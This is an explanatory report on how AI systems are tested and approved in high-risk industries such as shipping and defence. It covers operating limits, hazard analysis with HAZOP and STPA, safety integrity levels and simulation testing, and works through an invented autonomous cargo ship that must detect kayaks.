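# Testing AI Before Use in High-Risk Industries

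## How high-risk industries approve new technology

In high-risk industries such as shipping, defence, chemical processing, aviation and nuclear power, a machine failure can kill people, wreck property or damage the environment on a large scale. Before a new machine is put into use, its makers must provide evidence that it is safe enough, usually to someone who had no part in building it. Shipowners, armed forces and manufacturers now want to install artificial intelligence (AI) in these industries, where the approval process was developed for machines whose engineers could write down what every part was supposed to do.

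### Why testing comes before use

Engineers call such machines safety-critical. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, applies the term to systems whose failure can harm their users, the public or the environment. Harm to the public matters most here. A deckhand accepts some danger with the job, but a family whose sailing boat is hit by a cargo ship never agreed to any, and neither did the people who live downwind of a refinery.

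Serious failures are also rare, so industries learn little by waiting for them. Commercial jets had a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights in 2022. At that rate, according to the National Academies, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before being in a fatal accident. An airline that relied on crashes to expose a design fault might wait a long time and then lose a plane full of people. Finding errors early also saves money, because an error costs far more to fix late in development than while engineers are still writing the requirements.

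High-risk industries aim for tolerable risk rather than zero risk. Safety engineers combine how often a harm occurs with how severe it is, and compare the result with the level of risk that society will accept for a given use. Companies, regulators and the public have to debate and agree on that level, which depends on the setting. The same aircraft has a different tolerable risk in airline service than in military service, so an approval always applies to a particular use.

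### The usual order

An invented example illustrates the sequence. A small cargo ship works one stretch of coast, with a navigation system that steers and avoids traffic by itself. The owner and the builder first write down what the ship will do, where, and in what weather. They list the situations that could hurt somebody, such as a lost satellite signal or an unlit fishing boat, and decide how to guard against each. The system is tested in simulation before it steers the real ship. It is then tested at sea with a crew ready to take over, moving to harder conditions only after the easier ones have gone well. People from outside the project check the evidence. The authority then approves the ship with limits, such as sailing only in daylight and moderate wind. If the builder later changes the software or the owner wants a new route, they repeat the affected part of the work.

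Real procedures follow this outline closely. The International Maritime Organization's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, a voluntary set of rules for ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions, sets out five approval steps: preliminary design, approval of that design, testing and simulation, final approval, and operation. The steps may overlap, and designers often have to revise earlier documents in response to test results. The Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* describes the American sequence for major weapons: developmental testing, a decision called Milestone C, a small first production run, operational testing, and a decision on full production. The small production run comes before operational testing because testers need equipment that matches what the troops will get.

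### Who decides

Every merchant ship sails under the flag of a country, its flag state, whose maritime administration is responsible for the ship's safety certificates. Classification societies do much of the technical work. They set technical rules for ships and survey them, often on a flag state's behalf. In *What IMO’s MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, an article for the classification society DNV, Kasimatis expects flag states and classification societies to remain central to approving autonomous ships and to keep judging projects case by case. British guidance, *MGN 664 (MF) certification process for vessels using innovative technology*, likewise supplements a vessel's ordinary certification rather than replacing it.

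Older ship rules prescribe particular solutions, while newer, goal-based rules set an outcome and require the applicant to prove that the design achieves it. In *The transformation of maritime operations*, Molloy (2025) considers the prescriptive approach often unsuitable for AI. But he also reports that many in the industry have never worked with goal-based rules, and that their unfamiliarity has delayed approval even for trials.

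In defence, the people who test new equipment are not the ones who approve it. Under the US Department of Defense's instruction *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), operational test agencies try out equipment with trained operators in realistic conditions, including the threats it is likely to meet. A separate official, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, monitors selected programmes and reports on them independently. Only a senior acquisition official, the milestone decision authority, can order full production, after weighing the test reports. The review for this decision comes late, in what the Defense Acquisition University calls the production and deployment phase. In other countries the defence ministry makes the equivalent decision. Even after approval, a commander has to judge whether to use the system on a given day. Owen Daniels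 of Georgetown University says in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) that warfighters will determine when to deploy AI.

The independent part of this arrangement has shrunk. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) summarises an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered the Director's office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, and the number had recovered only to 45 by that September. The list of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in one fiscal year, though some left for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests or cancellation. GAO described a risk that faults would go undocumented, but there was no confirmed case of one reaching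 troops.

In factories and process plants, more parties share the decision. The plant's operator chooses to install a machine and must keep it within the rules afterwards. A regulator sets the legal duties. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration covers workplace robots in the United States, and the Machinery Regulation covers them in the European Union. Where the rules require a third party, a certification body examines the evidence that the product meets a published standard. Otherwise, the manufacturer may assess its own product. The National Academies committee found that regulators also get involved at different stages, with the American aviation authority generally joining early in development and the road-vehicle authority more often joining near the end. Some sector standards forbid certain uses of machine learning outright.

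### Verification and validation

These procedures repeatedly use two terms that are easy to confuse. Verification is checking that a system meets its technical requirements at a given stage of development. Validation is checking that the system is effective and safe in real operating conditions. The National Academies committee summarizes verification as checking whether the builders built the system correctly, and validation as checking whether they built the right system.

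Suppose the engineers of the invented cargo ship require its camera system to report any navigation buoy within one nautical mile. They verify this by playing recorded footage to the system and counting the buoys it misses. They validate the system by taking the ship out among real traffic. The system could pass verification perfectly and the ship could still hit a kayak, because nobody thought to require the system to detect kayaks. In *Definitions of terminology of MASS and autonomous systems* (2024), the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) proposed writing both verification and validation into the MASS Code so that such development mistakes are found before they cause accidents in operation.

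Engineers often draw the whole process as a letter V, with requirements and design down the left arm, construction at the bottom, and testing up the right arm. The drawing shows that testers need a written requirement or design to test against.

### The kinds of AI at issue

These industries use several kinds of AI. Perception systems turn sensor data into a description of what is there. Maven, a US military project started in 2017, detects and identifies objects in imagery and video so that analysts know where to look, according to GAO's October 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence*. Autonomous control systems also move the machine. The *Yara Birkeland*, which DNV describes as the first fully electric and autonomous container ship, has operated since 2022, though under human supervision.

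Other systems only advise an operator. The textbook chapter *Safety* gives the example of medical software that suggests an unsafe radiation dose to a physician. If the physician follows the suggestion, the patient suffers the same injury as if the software had controlled the machine. The chapter therefore advises judging the whole system, including the people in it, and never the model alone.

General-purpose models, built for many tasks rather than one defined use, are the newest form of AI in these industries. They work as assistants that answer questions or as agents that carry out a series of steps by themselves. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, an August 2026 commentary, describes US Central Command using the language model Claude, through a targeting platform, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of a campaign. When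 one product combines several of these forms, an assessor has to consider each one and how they interact.

### What learned components change

Most of the current interest and difficulty involves learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of written rules. A training program shows the component many examples, measures its errors and adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers to reduce them. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) names object detection and classification as typical tasks for such components. The old approval process is hard to apply to learned components because they have no readable specification, their behaviour depends on the training data, and their makers update them often.

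An ordinary component comes with a written specification of its function, but according to the National Academies committee, the specification for a learned component is its set of training examples. No engineer can state exactly which patterns of pixels amount to a fishing boat, which is why the component has to be trained. Inspecting the model does not help much either, because nobody can yet read its parameters and find the gaps in what it learned. Mathematical proofs exist for some narrow kinds of disturbance to an image, but the methods do not scale to large networks. The left arm of the V is therefore partly blank, and verification has to rely on testing.

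Dependence on training data makes test results harder to interpret. The National Academies committee describes a system for telling bears from dogs that had learned to treat snow in the background as evidence of a bear. A tester using pictures from the same collection would probably have passed it. Performance also drops when conditions differ from the training examples, such as when a hospital with different patients adopts a medical imaging system from a university clinic. Developers can add a detector for unfamiliar inputs, but its accuracy depends on whether the unfamiliar inputs known during development resemble those that appear later, which the committee concedes nobody can check before deployment.

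The same committee contrasts a 5 percent error rate, which it calls excellent on a standard image recognition test, with the failure rates below one in a billion that safety standards allow engineers to claim for critical subsystems. The two rates are only roughly comparable, because the first counts mistakes on single photographs and the second counts failures of a subsystem, and a ship's camera captures the same buoy hundreds of times as it approaches. But if fog or unusual paint causes the first miss, it may well cause the next hundred, so repeated images narrow the gap less than multiplying the error rates for single images would suggest. The committee concludes that statistical learning alone cannot close the gap and that designers have to plan for components that make mistakes.

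AI systems that work among the public need updates to stay safe, because they will meet vehicles and objects that did not exist when they were trained. The committee regards collecting new data and retraining as a requirement in such settings. Yet most safety standards call for new testing and certification after a change, and under the IMO Code a major software update can trigger an additional survey of the ship. Retraining to fix one fault may also change unrelated behaviour, so the hypothetical cargo ship's earlier test results may no longer apply to the improved system.

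General-purpose models make the problem worse because their suppliers may replace them within months. War on the Rocks contrasts them with earlier, narrow military systems, which did one task and stayed fixed, and argues that "test now, deploy forever" no longer works. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy nevertheless requires the department to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of release. Retraining also depends on someone monitoring the system in use. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that GAO surveyed officials from ten of the department's AI projects, a small sample of the 378 uses on record. Six had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

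## Defining the use, its limits and its hazards

A useful test needs defined conditions and a result that counts as a pass. Engineers get both earlier in the project by turning each limit and hazard into a checkable requirement, so a hazard that nobody listed will probably never be tested. The IMO makes the link between hazards and tests explicit for autonomous ships. The applicant's test plan must cover the high-risk functions from the risk assessment, the boundary conditions, incorrect and unexpected inputs, the system's reaction to faults, and its fallback states.

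*Certifying for Operate Safely*, by Baker and Balfour, describes a trial in which this preparation was incomplete. The Royal Navy had fitted an ordinary small boat with an autonomy package so it could operate without a crew. The demonstration team had a trial plan with success criteria, but the regulators watching had no specific criteria for deciding that the boat was safe. This account comes from the applicants' side, and regulators might describe the day differently. Even so, a demonstration without agreed pass criteria leaves the decision to observers' impressions.

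### The concept of operations

The first document is the concept of operations, which describes what a system will do, where, with whom and under what limits. IMO's template covers the ship's functions, its technical characteristics, the tasks of its people, and limits on conditions such as wind, sea state, visibility, daylight and radio coverage. The applicant has to propose and defend the numbers for these limits. For example, IMO's sample traffic limit is no more than "X" ships within six nautical miles, with X left for the applicant to set.

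A good document also states what the vessel will not do, and Baker and Balfour found that this matters far more when the vessel has no crew. A British Type 23 frigate can carry more than 120 people at over 20 knots in the worst sea state on the scale, for the broad purpose of "military operations". Baker and Balfour's uncrewed boat could operate only within a set area to experiment with autonomous systems.

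The invented cargo ship sails at 10 knots, in daylight, with an officer on the bridge who can take over. Its navigation system uses a daylight camera, a thermal camera and a radar. A learned component finds small craft in the camera images and passes their positions to ordinary software that steers around them. The hazard considered here is that the ship fails to detect a kayak in its path.

### Envelope, design domain and fallback state

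IMO separates the limits of a ship from the limits of the systems on it. The operational envelope is the set of capabilities and limits within which the whole ship may operate. The operational design domain is the set of conditions under which one system or function works as intended, including internal conditions such as a failed part. In research with the University of Warwick, the classification society Lloyd's Register describes the envelope as an extension of the design domain. The envelope adds the ship's possible configurations, its changes between states, and the division of tasks between people and automation.

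Those additions explain why one system can leave its design domain while the ship stays inside its envelope. Suppose low sun dazzles the invented ship's daylight camera. That camera is outside its design domain, but the thermal camera picks up the kayaker's body heat, so the ship as a whole can still avoid the kayak. IMO calls this a degraded state, in which the ship may continue with less backup.

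Fog is worse than losing one camera because it weakens both at once. IMO asks applicants to plan for foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, as well as for single failures. A list of backups can overstate the protection they provide if nobody has checked whether the same weather disables all of them.

When the ship cannot stay inside its envelope, it enters a fallback state, a predefined safe condition. The applicant has to assess the risks of this state as well, and it must be possible to test how the ship enters and leaves it. A ship may need several fallback states because stopping is not always safe. In a narrow channel, a stopped ship may block other traffic or drift aground. If conditions go beyond what the fallback state can handle, the crew turns to a contingency plan. A ship outside its envelope and not in a fallback state is in what IMO calls an unsafe state.

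The Code is somewhat inconsistent in its use of "fallback state". Its chapter on system design uses the term for a system that keeps operating at reduced performance after a failure, which sounds more like the degraded state of the earlier chapter. It would help if applicants wrote down which meaning they intend, because testing whether a system can keep operating is different from testing whether it can retreat.

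### HAZOP: asking how each function could deviate

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a structured meeting that includes people who designed the system and people who will operate it. The method comes from the chemical industry, where teams apply it to pipes and vessels, but it works on any function with a stated purpose.

The team first divides the system into parts and writes down what each part should do. The leader then applies a fixed list of guide words to each description to suggest possible deviations. Common guide words are *no*, *more*, *less*, *part of*, *as well as*, *reverse*, *other than*, *early* and *late*. The team discards deviations that make no physical sense and records the possible causes, consequences and existing safeguards for the rest. If the safeguards look weak, someone is assigned to improve them.

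On the invented ship, one of the system's functions is to report small craft ahead to the steering software. *No* means the system never reports a kayak. *Late* means it reports the kayak when the ship is too close to turn. *Other than* means it reports the kayak as a buoy, which matters because a buoy stays where it is. *More* means it reports craft that do not exist. If it keeps mistaking waves for boats, the ship will keep swerving, which can endanger the real boats beside it.

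The team can easily list the consequences of these deviations, but the causes are harder to identify. It can list a dirty lens or a broken cable, as it would for any camera. Yet even with a clean lens and sound hardware, the learned component may miss a grey kayak on grey water because few training images showed that combination, and no guide word leads the team to this cause. HAZOP therefore identifies the dangerous output but not the inputs that produce it, which a tester needs to know.

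### STPA: asking how control could fail

The engineer Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which starts from how a system is controlled instead of from deviations. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) explains that hazards can come from unsafe interactions among parts, "none of which may have failed". STPA therefore suits a detector that misses a kayak while behaving exactly as its training led it to.

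The analysis has four steps. On the invented ship they would go as follows.

1. The analysts define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. The loss is the death of a kayaker, and the hazard is the ship passing too close to a small craft.
2. They draw the control structure. The officer supervises the navigation software, the software commands the rudder and engine, and the cameras and radar send information back.
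3. They take each control action and ask how it could be unsafe. The software might fail to order a turn when a kayak lies ahead, order a turn towards a second kayak, order the turn too late, or end it before the ship is clear.
4. They work out how each unsafe action could arise, and call each explanation a loss scenario.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) divides the loss scenarios into two groups. In the first, the controller issues an unsafe command, often because its process model (its internal picture of the situation) is wrong. For example, the steering software holds its course because the camera component wrongly reported clear water. In the second, the controller issues the right command but the ship does not carry it out properly, perhaps because the rudder responds slowly. The analysts then write requirements that would block each scenario,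 a task that *RL-STPA* (2026) counts as a fifth step. If the requirements call for a new part, such as a separate warning system, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) has the analysts repeat the process on the revised structure. It also acknowledges that the process takes a lot of labour and needs experts.

STPA works better than HAZOP for this ship because the learned component only supplies information. The controller is ordinary software, and an analyst can read its process model. If the builder had instead trained one network to turn camera images directly into rudder commands, the analyst would have no separate process model to read and could not tell from reading the network why it chose a command. *RL-STPA* argues that analysts have to reinterpret the usual steps for controllers of this kind, which learn by trial and reward.

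Even on the easier design, STPA shares HAZOP's main gap. Analysts can write "the camera component does not report the kayak" as a cause, but they cannot list the images on which this will happen. STPA is also a worst-case method. It identifies scenarios that could kill somebody but does not estimate how often they will occur.

### Safety integrity levels

Industry addresses frequency with IEC 61508, the basic international standard for safety functions in electrical and electronic systems. A safety function brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, to guard against a specific dangerous event. A typical example is an emergency shutdown that closes a gas valve. The standard grades the required reliability of these functions in four safety integrity levels (SILs), from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest).

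If a function has to act no more than once a year, engineers measure how likely it is to fail when needed. If it has to act more often, or all the time, they measure the number of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Low demand: chance of failing when needed | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 per 100,000 hours to 1 per million hours |
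| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 per million to 1 per 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 per 10 million to 1 per 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 per 100 million to 1 per billion hours |

The shutdown valve normally belongs in the middle column. Collision avoidance on a coastal ship belongs in the right-hand column, because the ship needs it on every voyage. Using the wrong column can make a function look much safer than it is. For example, a function that fails once in 50 uses meets SIL 1 in the middle column, but not in the right-hand column, which applies if the ship uses it every day.

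A learned component must stay within these figures. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that engineers must include the component's errors in the allowance for dangerous failures, and that they cannot simply count wrong classifications, because some errors matter much more than others. For the ship, overlooking a kayak is more dangerous than mistaking a gull for a buoy, so it must happen less often.

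Besides numerical targets, the standard has tables that recommend or discourage particular development methods at each SIL, because not every design mistake can be measured as a rate. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) interprets the standard as advising against AI at SIL 2 and above because AI may make software harder to understand, predict and test. It adds that railway, process-industry and machinery standards are similarly rigid, and that nuclear and aviation standards ban AI at high integrity levels. *AI at work* (2021) interprets the same table entry more narrowly, as covering AI used for error correction, on which the standard is neutral at SIL 1. The narrower reading seems safer. An entry about software that corrects its own faults does not settle whether a camera may use a neural network to find kayaks, although the reasons for the entry also apply to the camera.

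### How TR 5469 sorts uses of AI

In January 2024, the two main international standards bodies jointly published a technical report that treats the subject more directly, TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2024). It gives an example of a scheme that classifies AI on two scales, one for how close the AI is to the safety function and one for how well existing safety standards can deal with the technology.

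The first scale has six usage levels:

- **A1**: the AI is part of the safety-related system and can make its decisions automatically.
- **A2**: the AI is part of that system but cannot make such decisions, as when it only runs diagnostics.
- **B1**: engineers use the AI only during development, and the function they develop with it can make automated decisions.
- **B2**: engineers use the AI only during development, and no automated decision-making is possible.
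- **C**: the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the function has to act.
- **D**: the AI is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because the designers have separated the two well enough.

The second scale has three classes. The final draft from ISO/IEC (2023) puts a technology in Class I if engineers can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards. They can do so only in part for a Class II technology, and existing methods do not work for Class III, according to *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026).

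That last work applies the scheme to an AI system that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread through an enclosed space, so that operators understand the danger sooner. A separate emergency shutdown, built on conventional logic, provides the protection. The designers therefore chose level D, which lets them apply existing safety measures and update the model while it is in service. The shutdown is clearly independent, but the rating is open to question. The shutdown will have to act less often if better warnings lead operators to stop leaks early, and more often if the predictions are falsely reassuring. ISO/IEC gives almost exactly that effect as its example of level C.

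This arrangement is harder to use on the invented ship. A conventional safety function, separate from the learned component, could slow the ship whenever the radar finds an object ahead, but it would miss kayaks, which are low, small and mostly plastic and return a weak radar echo. The builder added the learned component to detect them. Because the AI provides the protection against this hazard, it should be classified as A1, probably with a technology in Class II or III. That classification does not forbid the design, but the older standards do not explain how to produce the evidence the builder will need.

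TR 5469 gives advice but sets no requirements. Its successor, the technical specification TS 22440, will have three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. According to DIN, the German standards body, engineers are to use the requirements alongside existing functional safety standards. BSI, its British counterpart, describes a joint working group of AI and functional safety specialists. ISO/IEC registered the first part as a project in May 2024. The third part was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026. A committee draft can change a good deal, so a builder designing a ship now would be unwise to treat its wording as settled.

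### Limits and a pass mark for the invented ship

The team can now turn the kayak hazard into numbers. All of them are invented, but the method is ordinary engineering.

The system needs 30 seconds of images to confirm a small craft. If the software does not turn the ship, the officer may need 60 seconds to respond. The turn itself takes 120 seconds, which brings the total to 210. The ship does 10 knots and the kayak may be coming towards it at up to 5, so they close at up to 15 knots, or about 7.7 metres per second. At that speed, they cover about 1,620 metres in 210 seconds. With a 200-metre passing margin, the system has to start confirming the kayak at about 1,820 metres, just under one nautical mile.

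*Visibility.* A person can see the coast from much farther away than a camera can detect a small, dull object. The team assumes the camera works reliably to half the reported visibility and sets a minimum of two nautical miles.

*Sea state.* A seated kayaker rises less than a metre above the water and disappears behind larger waves. If waves arrive every five seconds, the 30-second confirmation period allows about six glimpses from the crests. The team sets the limit at sea state 3, where waves reach at most 1.25 metres, because breaking crests in rougher water start to look like small craft.

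*Fallback state.* If visibility drops below two miles, the ship alerts the officer and slows to 4 knots. The closing speed then falls to 9 knots and, if the turn still takes two minutes, the required detection distance falls to roughly 0.6 nautical miles. The turn may take longer because a ship responds less well to its rudder at low speed, so the team will have to measure it. If fog cuts visibility below 0.6 miles, slowing is not enough and the contingency plan applies.

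These limits depend on the assumption that the other vessel is a kayak. A motorboat coming the other way at 20 knots would double the closing speed, and the ship would have to confirm it from nearly two miles away. The builder has to show separately that the radar can do this.

On the pass mark, Mariani (2023) writes in *Functional Safety and AI technologies* that a learned function needs a definition of a correct output and of the range of inputs under evaluation. He also distinguishes scores for single pixels, single images, sequences of images and whole datasets. Sequences suit the ship best, because it has one chance to avoid a kayak on each approach, however many images the camera takes. The team's criterion is that, within the stated limits, the system must confirm a kayak-sized craft on a collision course before it comes within one nautical mile, and must not then lose it for more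 than ten seconds. The system may fail on no more than one approach in 100.

A failure rate of one approach in 100 needs to be justified. Suppose the ship meets such a craft every 200 hours. If the system misses one in 100 and nobody else notices, the ship bears down on a kayak about once every 20,000 hours, which is five times too often even for SIL 1. If the officer catches nine out of ten misses, the interval rises to 200,000 hours, within the SIL 1 range. This calculation fails if whatever hid the kayak from the camera also hid it from the officer. It also covers only the numerical part of a SIL, and proving a rate of one in 100 takes many approaches.

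A classification certificate might not cover the intended use, its limits or its hazards. Baker and Balfour report that to certify uncrewed vessels, Lloyd's Register checks whether a boat starts and stops on command, but not its stopping distances or the range at which it can identify other objects. They partly defend Lloyd's Register, because the rules for crewed ships draw on thousands of past incidents and no such record exists for uncrewed ones.

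### Can anyone specify the open sea?

A critic may object that this precision is misleading. The team thought of a kayak, but the sea also holds swimmers, paddleboards, half-sunk containers and things nobody on the team has seen. No list can cover everything in an open environment, so a test plan that starts from one will always be incomplete. ISO/IEC accepts much of this objection and names complex environments and vague specifications as risk factors. It also warns that more training on common cases can make a model worse at handling rare but critical ones.

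Crewed ships face the same open sea, but nobody requires their builders to list every situation the ship might meet. The frigate's permission to perform military operations, for example, includes no such list. Baker and Balfour ask whether authorities hold autonomous vessels to a higher standard simply because they do not trust them. The question is fair, but authorities have centuries of evidence about how crews cope with surprises and very little about how learned components do.

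Builders cannot specify every condition a ship may meet at sea, but they do not need to if the system operates only in the conditions they have specified and can detect when it leaves them. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) relies on this idea. Each autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is inside its design domain, and the crew should get an alert when a critical system has left that domain or is about to.

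The reply works for limits that can be measured by sensors independent of the learned component, such as limits on visibility, wave height, position and speed. The warning may still come late, because a visibility sensor on the mast measures the air around the ship and the fog bank may be a mile ahead. The team can allow for that with a wider margin.

Measured limits work much less well for unfamiliar objects. A clear, calm day satisfies every limit, but the component may still encounter a swimmer in a dark wetsuit, which it never learned to recognise. To notice this, the system would need a detector for unfamiliar inputs, and the National Academies committee conceded that nobody can fully check such a detector before deployment.

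The Royal Navy team kept its boat in a controlled area behind an electronic boundary, and an emergency stop switched off the automation if the connection failed. Keeping outsiders away protected them whether or not the boat could recognise them. The owner of a cargo ship on a public coast cannot clear the water of swimmers, but can choose a route far from beaches and keep the officer on lookout as a condition of approval. The testers can also put objects in the water that the developers have never seen.

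## Simulation and laboratory tests

Testers can learn a good deal about a ship's navigation system before it goes on the water, while a failure to detect a kayak harms nobody. They usually test the learned component by itself on recorded data, then run the navigation software in a simulated world, and finally connect the ship's real hardware to the simulator. Each step includes more of the real ship and can reveal faults that the earlier tests could not.

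The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because a small change in the input can change the output. Testers therefore have to choose their tests carefully.

### Held-out data

Held-out data consists of recordings that the developers did not use for training. People label what is actually in each recording, and the testers compare those labels with the component's output. For the hypothetical cargo ship, each recording is a sequence of images from one approach, because the pass mark is based on the number of approaches.

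The developers should hold back whole voyages for the test set. If they split individual images at random between the training and test sets, test images would show the same kayaks as training images taken a fraction of a second earlier, and the component's score would be too high.

Suppose the test set has 2,000 sequences, and 200 of them contain a kayak.

| | Component reports a kayak | Component reports nothing |
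|---|---|---|
| Kayak present | 180 detections | 20 misses |
| No kayak | 60 false alarms | 1,740 correct |

Recall is the share of real kayaks that the component found, here 180 out of 200, or 90 percent. Precision is the share of its reports that were right, here 180 out of 240, or 75 percent. Accuracy is the share of all sequences it got right, here 96 percent. Accuracy is the highest of the three figures but the least useful, since a component that never reported anything would still be 90 percent accurate.

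The team's pass mark is a recall of 99 percent, or one miss in 100 approaches, so this component fails. The builder could make it report kayaks when it is less certain. It might then find 198 of the 200 but raise 400 false alarms, and precision would fall to 33 percent. A ship that keeps turning to avoid waves is dangerous too, so the team needs limits on both misses and false alarms.

Precision also depends on how common kayaks are in the test set. If only one sequence in 100 had a kayak, the same component would find 18 out of 20 and raise about 66 false alarms, so its precision would be 21 percent while its recall stayed at 90 percent. A test set full of kayaks is therefore an efficient way to measure recall, but it overstates the precision to expect on a coast where kayaks are rare.

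Held-out data can reveal which craft, colours and lighting the component handles badly. Testers can also make recordings harder by altering them. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) describes a tool called DeepTest that changes the brightness, contrast or rotation of images to look for new errors. The same article notes that the Pentagon may hold sensitive data that it cannot share with a contractor. This hinders training but could help testing, because the contractor cannot tune a model to data it has never had.

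These tests cannot show how the steering software will respond to a detection. They also cannot reveal problems with situations missing from both the training and test recordings, as with the system that had learned to recognise bears by the snow behind them.

### Software in a simulated world

Unlike a recording, a simulator responds to the navigation software. The software's commands move a simulated ship, and the ship's new position determines what data the software receives next. Testers set the weather and the positions, courses and speeds of other vessels. They measure how close the ship came to the other vessels and when it began to turn, and check whether it followed the international rules for preventing collisions at sea (COLREGs).

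This can reveal poor decisions and the unsafe interactions between working parts that STPA looks for. Different companies may make those parts, so Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues use co-simulation in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026). Each company supplies a compiled model that exposes only its inputs and outputs, and a controlling program passes values between the models at set times. This keeps the companies' designs secret, but testers cannot see everything that happens inside the models.

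Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems*, describe how DNV researchers automated such tests. The paper, presented at the safety conference ESREL, is a review and reports no experiment of its own. The method is a loop:

1. A scenario manager sets up the environment and the other vessels.
2. The simulator runs the encounter with the navigation software in control.
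3. A program called the test oracle evaluates the result against the rules.
4. A search program uses the results to choose new scenarios close to those where the software did badly.

People still configure the loop, check individual cases and investigate odd results. The paper uses a long-tailed curve to explain why so many runs are needed. Some situations will occur within months of operation, and others perhaps once in 100 years. Testing moves along the curve to rarer situations until the remaining risk is acceptable, though the paper does not specify where that point is.

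Writing the oracle is difficult because the COLREGs use phrases such as "ample time" and "good seamanship". *Quantifying Protocol Evaluation for Autonomous Collision Avoidance*, by Woerner, Benjamin and colleagues, proposed numerical scores as a step towards a "road test" for autonomous vessels. A later paper, *An approach to establishing evaluation criteria for unmanned surface vessel manoeuvres*, uses scores to compare versions of the software but leaves the passing score to future research. A builder can therefore tell which version steers better, but not whether either is safe enough to release.

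### Choosing scenarios

In *Safety Assessment of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Hake, Austel and colleagues (2025) start from a hazard analysis and aim the tests at risky encounters. They reject the simpler method of letting a simulated ship sail until it has gone far enough without an accident, because the distance would be prohibitively large and most of it would be empty sea.

Their example is a ship about 40 metres long. In one basic scenario, a vessel doing 8 to 11 knots comes up behind another doing 3 to 6 knots, starting at least 700 metres away. The analysts combine the scenario with an action, such as changing course, and apply guide words much like those of a HAZOP. The guide word *less*, for example, gives a course change that is too small. They write the resulting test case in a formal visual notation, and a solver finds routes for the vessels that satisfy it. A monitoring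 program then checks whether the ship met its requirements and whether the test followed the plan, since real boats rarely keep exactly to a planned route.

Scenarios can also come from standard encounters under the COLREGs, from records of real traffic, or from programs that generate new encounters. *From Vessel Trajectories to Safety-Critical Encounter Scenarios* (2026) treats these approaches as complementary. Standard encounters are easy to interpret and repeat, while generated ones can include situations that haven't happened yet. Traffic records usually come from the identification signals that ships broadcast. Small craft such as kayaks usually don't send these signals, so a test set made only from traffic records would contain very few of them.

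However testers find their scenarios, they need to know how much of the range of possible conditions those scenarios cover. Suppose the team for the invented ship varies five factors: visibility, wave height, sun angle, the kayak's colour and its direction of approach. With four levels of each, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations.

The team can cover every pair of levels with far fewer runs. There are ten ways to choose two of the five factors, and each choice has 16 combinations of levels, which makes 160 pairs. Each run sets all five factors, so it covers ten pairs. Sixteen runs can therefore cover all 160 if no pair occurs twice, and mathematicians have found arrangements that achieve this. The 16 runs will include the conditions for any fault that depends on only one or two of these factors.

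There are ten ways to choose three factors, each with 64 combinations, which makes 640 three-factor combinations. Sixteen runs cover only 160 of them. If the component misses grey kayaks only when the sun is low and the waves are high, the 16 runs have a one in four chance of including that combination. Covering every three-factor combination takes 64 runs, still far fewer than 1,024. But even all 1,024 runs would not reveal a problem with paddleboards, because the type of craft was not one of the factors.

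### Searching for failures

Another approach, adaptive stress testing, trains a program to find ways to make a system fail, with greater rewards for more likely failures. Researchers first used it on aircraft collision avoidance. Sitorus and colleagues gave such a program control of several simulated ships and trained it to cause a collision with a vessel that was using a collision-avoidance system. They discouraged abrupt course changes so that the attacking ships would behave somewhat like real ones. Because co-simulation hides part of the system's state, they also gave the program a memory of what it had observed.

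Sitorus and colleagues report that the trained program worked in different kinds of encounter, improved with further training, and could be made effective against another version of the collision-avoidance system. The last result could help builders who update their software often, since they would not have to design a new set of tests for each version.

If a search finds no collisions, the system may be safe or the search may have been poor. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) makes the same point about stress testing in aviation, which cannot guarantee performance because it does not try every scenario. A person also needs to review the collisions that a search does find. If three ships deliberately box in a fourth, no software could get it out, so the builder learns little from the crash.

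### Real hardware, simulated sea

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the ship's real control computer to the simulator. The simulator produces the signals that the cameras, radar and satellite receiver would send. The computer's rudder and engine commands go back to the simulator instead of to the steering gear. Engineers can add other real parts, such as the steering controller, one at a time. Vasanthan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Tornese and colleagues that used this method on a collision-avoidance system.

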